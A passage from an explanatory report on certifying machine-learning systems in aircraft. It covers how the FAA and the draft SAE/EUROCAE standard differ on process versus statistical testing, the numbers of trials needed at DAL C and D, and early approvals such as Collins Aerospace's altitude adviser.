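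For the runway detector, the limit depends on how the aircraft uses the result. If the system only displays a position to pilots who can see the runway, its failure might count as minor or major. If it steers the aircraft to the ground with no independent check, a failure could be catastrophic, and no current EASA or industry text would support an approval. Restricting the system to clear daylight also helps the safety argument, because pilots can compare its answer with their own view of the runway.

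### Does a careful process justify approval?

SAE International and EUROCAE argue that the draft standard limits risk through a combination of safeguards. Engineers must stay within its limits on criticality and learning type, assess the hazards before using it, and produce more evidence the more severe the effect of a failure would be.

Conventional flight-control software is a strong precedent for this argument. Authorities accepted that software based on its development process, and decades of service have largely justified their trust.

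The opposing view is that a record of careful development does not show how often the model will fail. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects an applicant to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and for the completeness of its data. The applicant must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

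The FAA's objection is persuasive because a trained model can still make errors after everyone has followed the process, and the number of completed objectives does not measure how often it does. The committee itself, in its presentation, treats safety in machine learning as performance against thresholds. Engineers need enough independent trials to show that a model meets a threshold.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system at the edge of its ODD may stop giving answers, or produce a made-up one without alerting the crew. A development process can require a monitor to detect this, but only tests can show how often the monitor works. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, likewise calls for better ways to manage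 uncertainty in these models and more research on real-time monitoring.

The disagreement matters less at DAL D. A failure there has a minor effect, and 3,000 hours of failure-free testing is feasible, so an applicant can reasonably base much of the argument on process rigour and restricted use. At DAL C, an applicant would need something closer to 300,000 independent trials, or a safeguard that lowers the reliability required of the model. If an independent check catches 99% of the detector's wrong positions, the detector needs a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 for the combination to reach 1 in 100,000. About 3,000 failure-free approaches would support the detector's rate.

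The applicant would also have to prove the 99% figure, which takes about 300 realistic wrong positions with none missed. If fog or glare makes both the detector and the check fail, their failures are not independent and the calculation underestimates the risk. Even so, combining the detector with the check looks like a more practical route to DAL C than testing the detector alone.

### Approvals so far

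EASA has been handling early applications case by case, using special conditions and certification review items to set out what each applicant must show. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied and that the first formal approvals were likely by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be runway-overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection.

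In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reported the European certification of a runway-overrun warning system. Dubois named this type of system, but it can work without machine learning, so the approval alone is not evidence that EASA has certified a learned component. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA named no approved system and described AI for assisting aircrew as still being explored. The same month, Ryan reported demonstrations of cockpit AI systems in Cologne.

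The most concrete result comes from the United States, where Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose a DAL D function for this first attempt. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement defines what evidence would satisfy the rules but does not approve a product.

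The altitude adviser is also a much easier case than a runway detector. Its network replaces an existing algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. Testing a runway detector on real camera images requires an accurate label for each image and another landing for each new independent trial.
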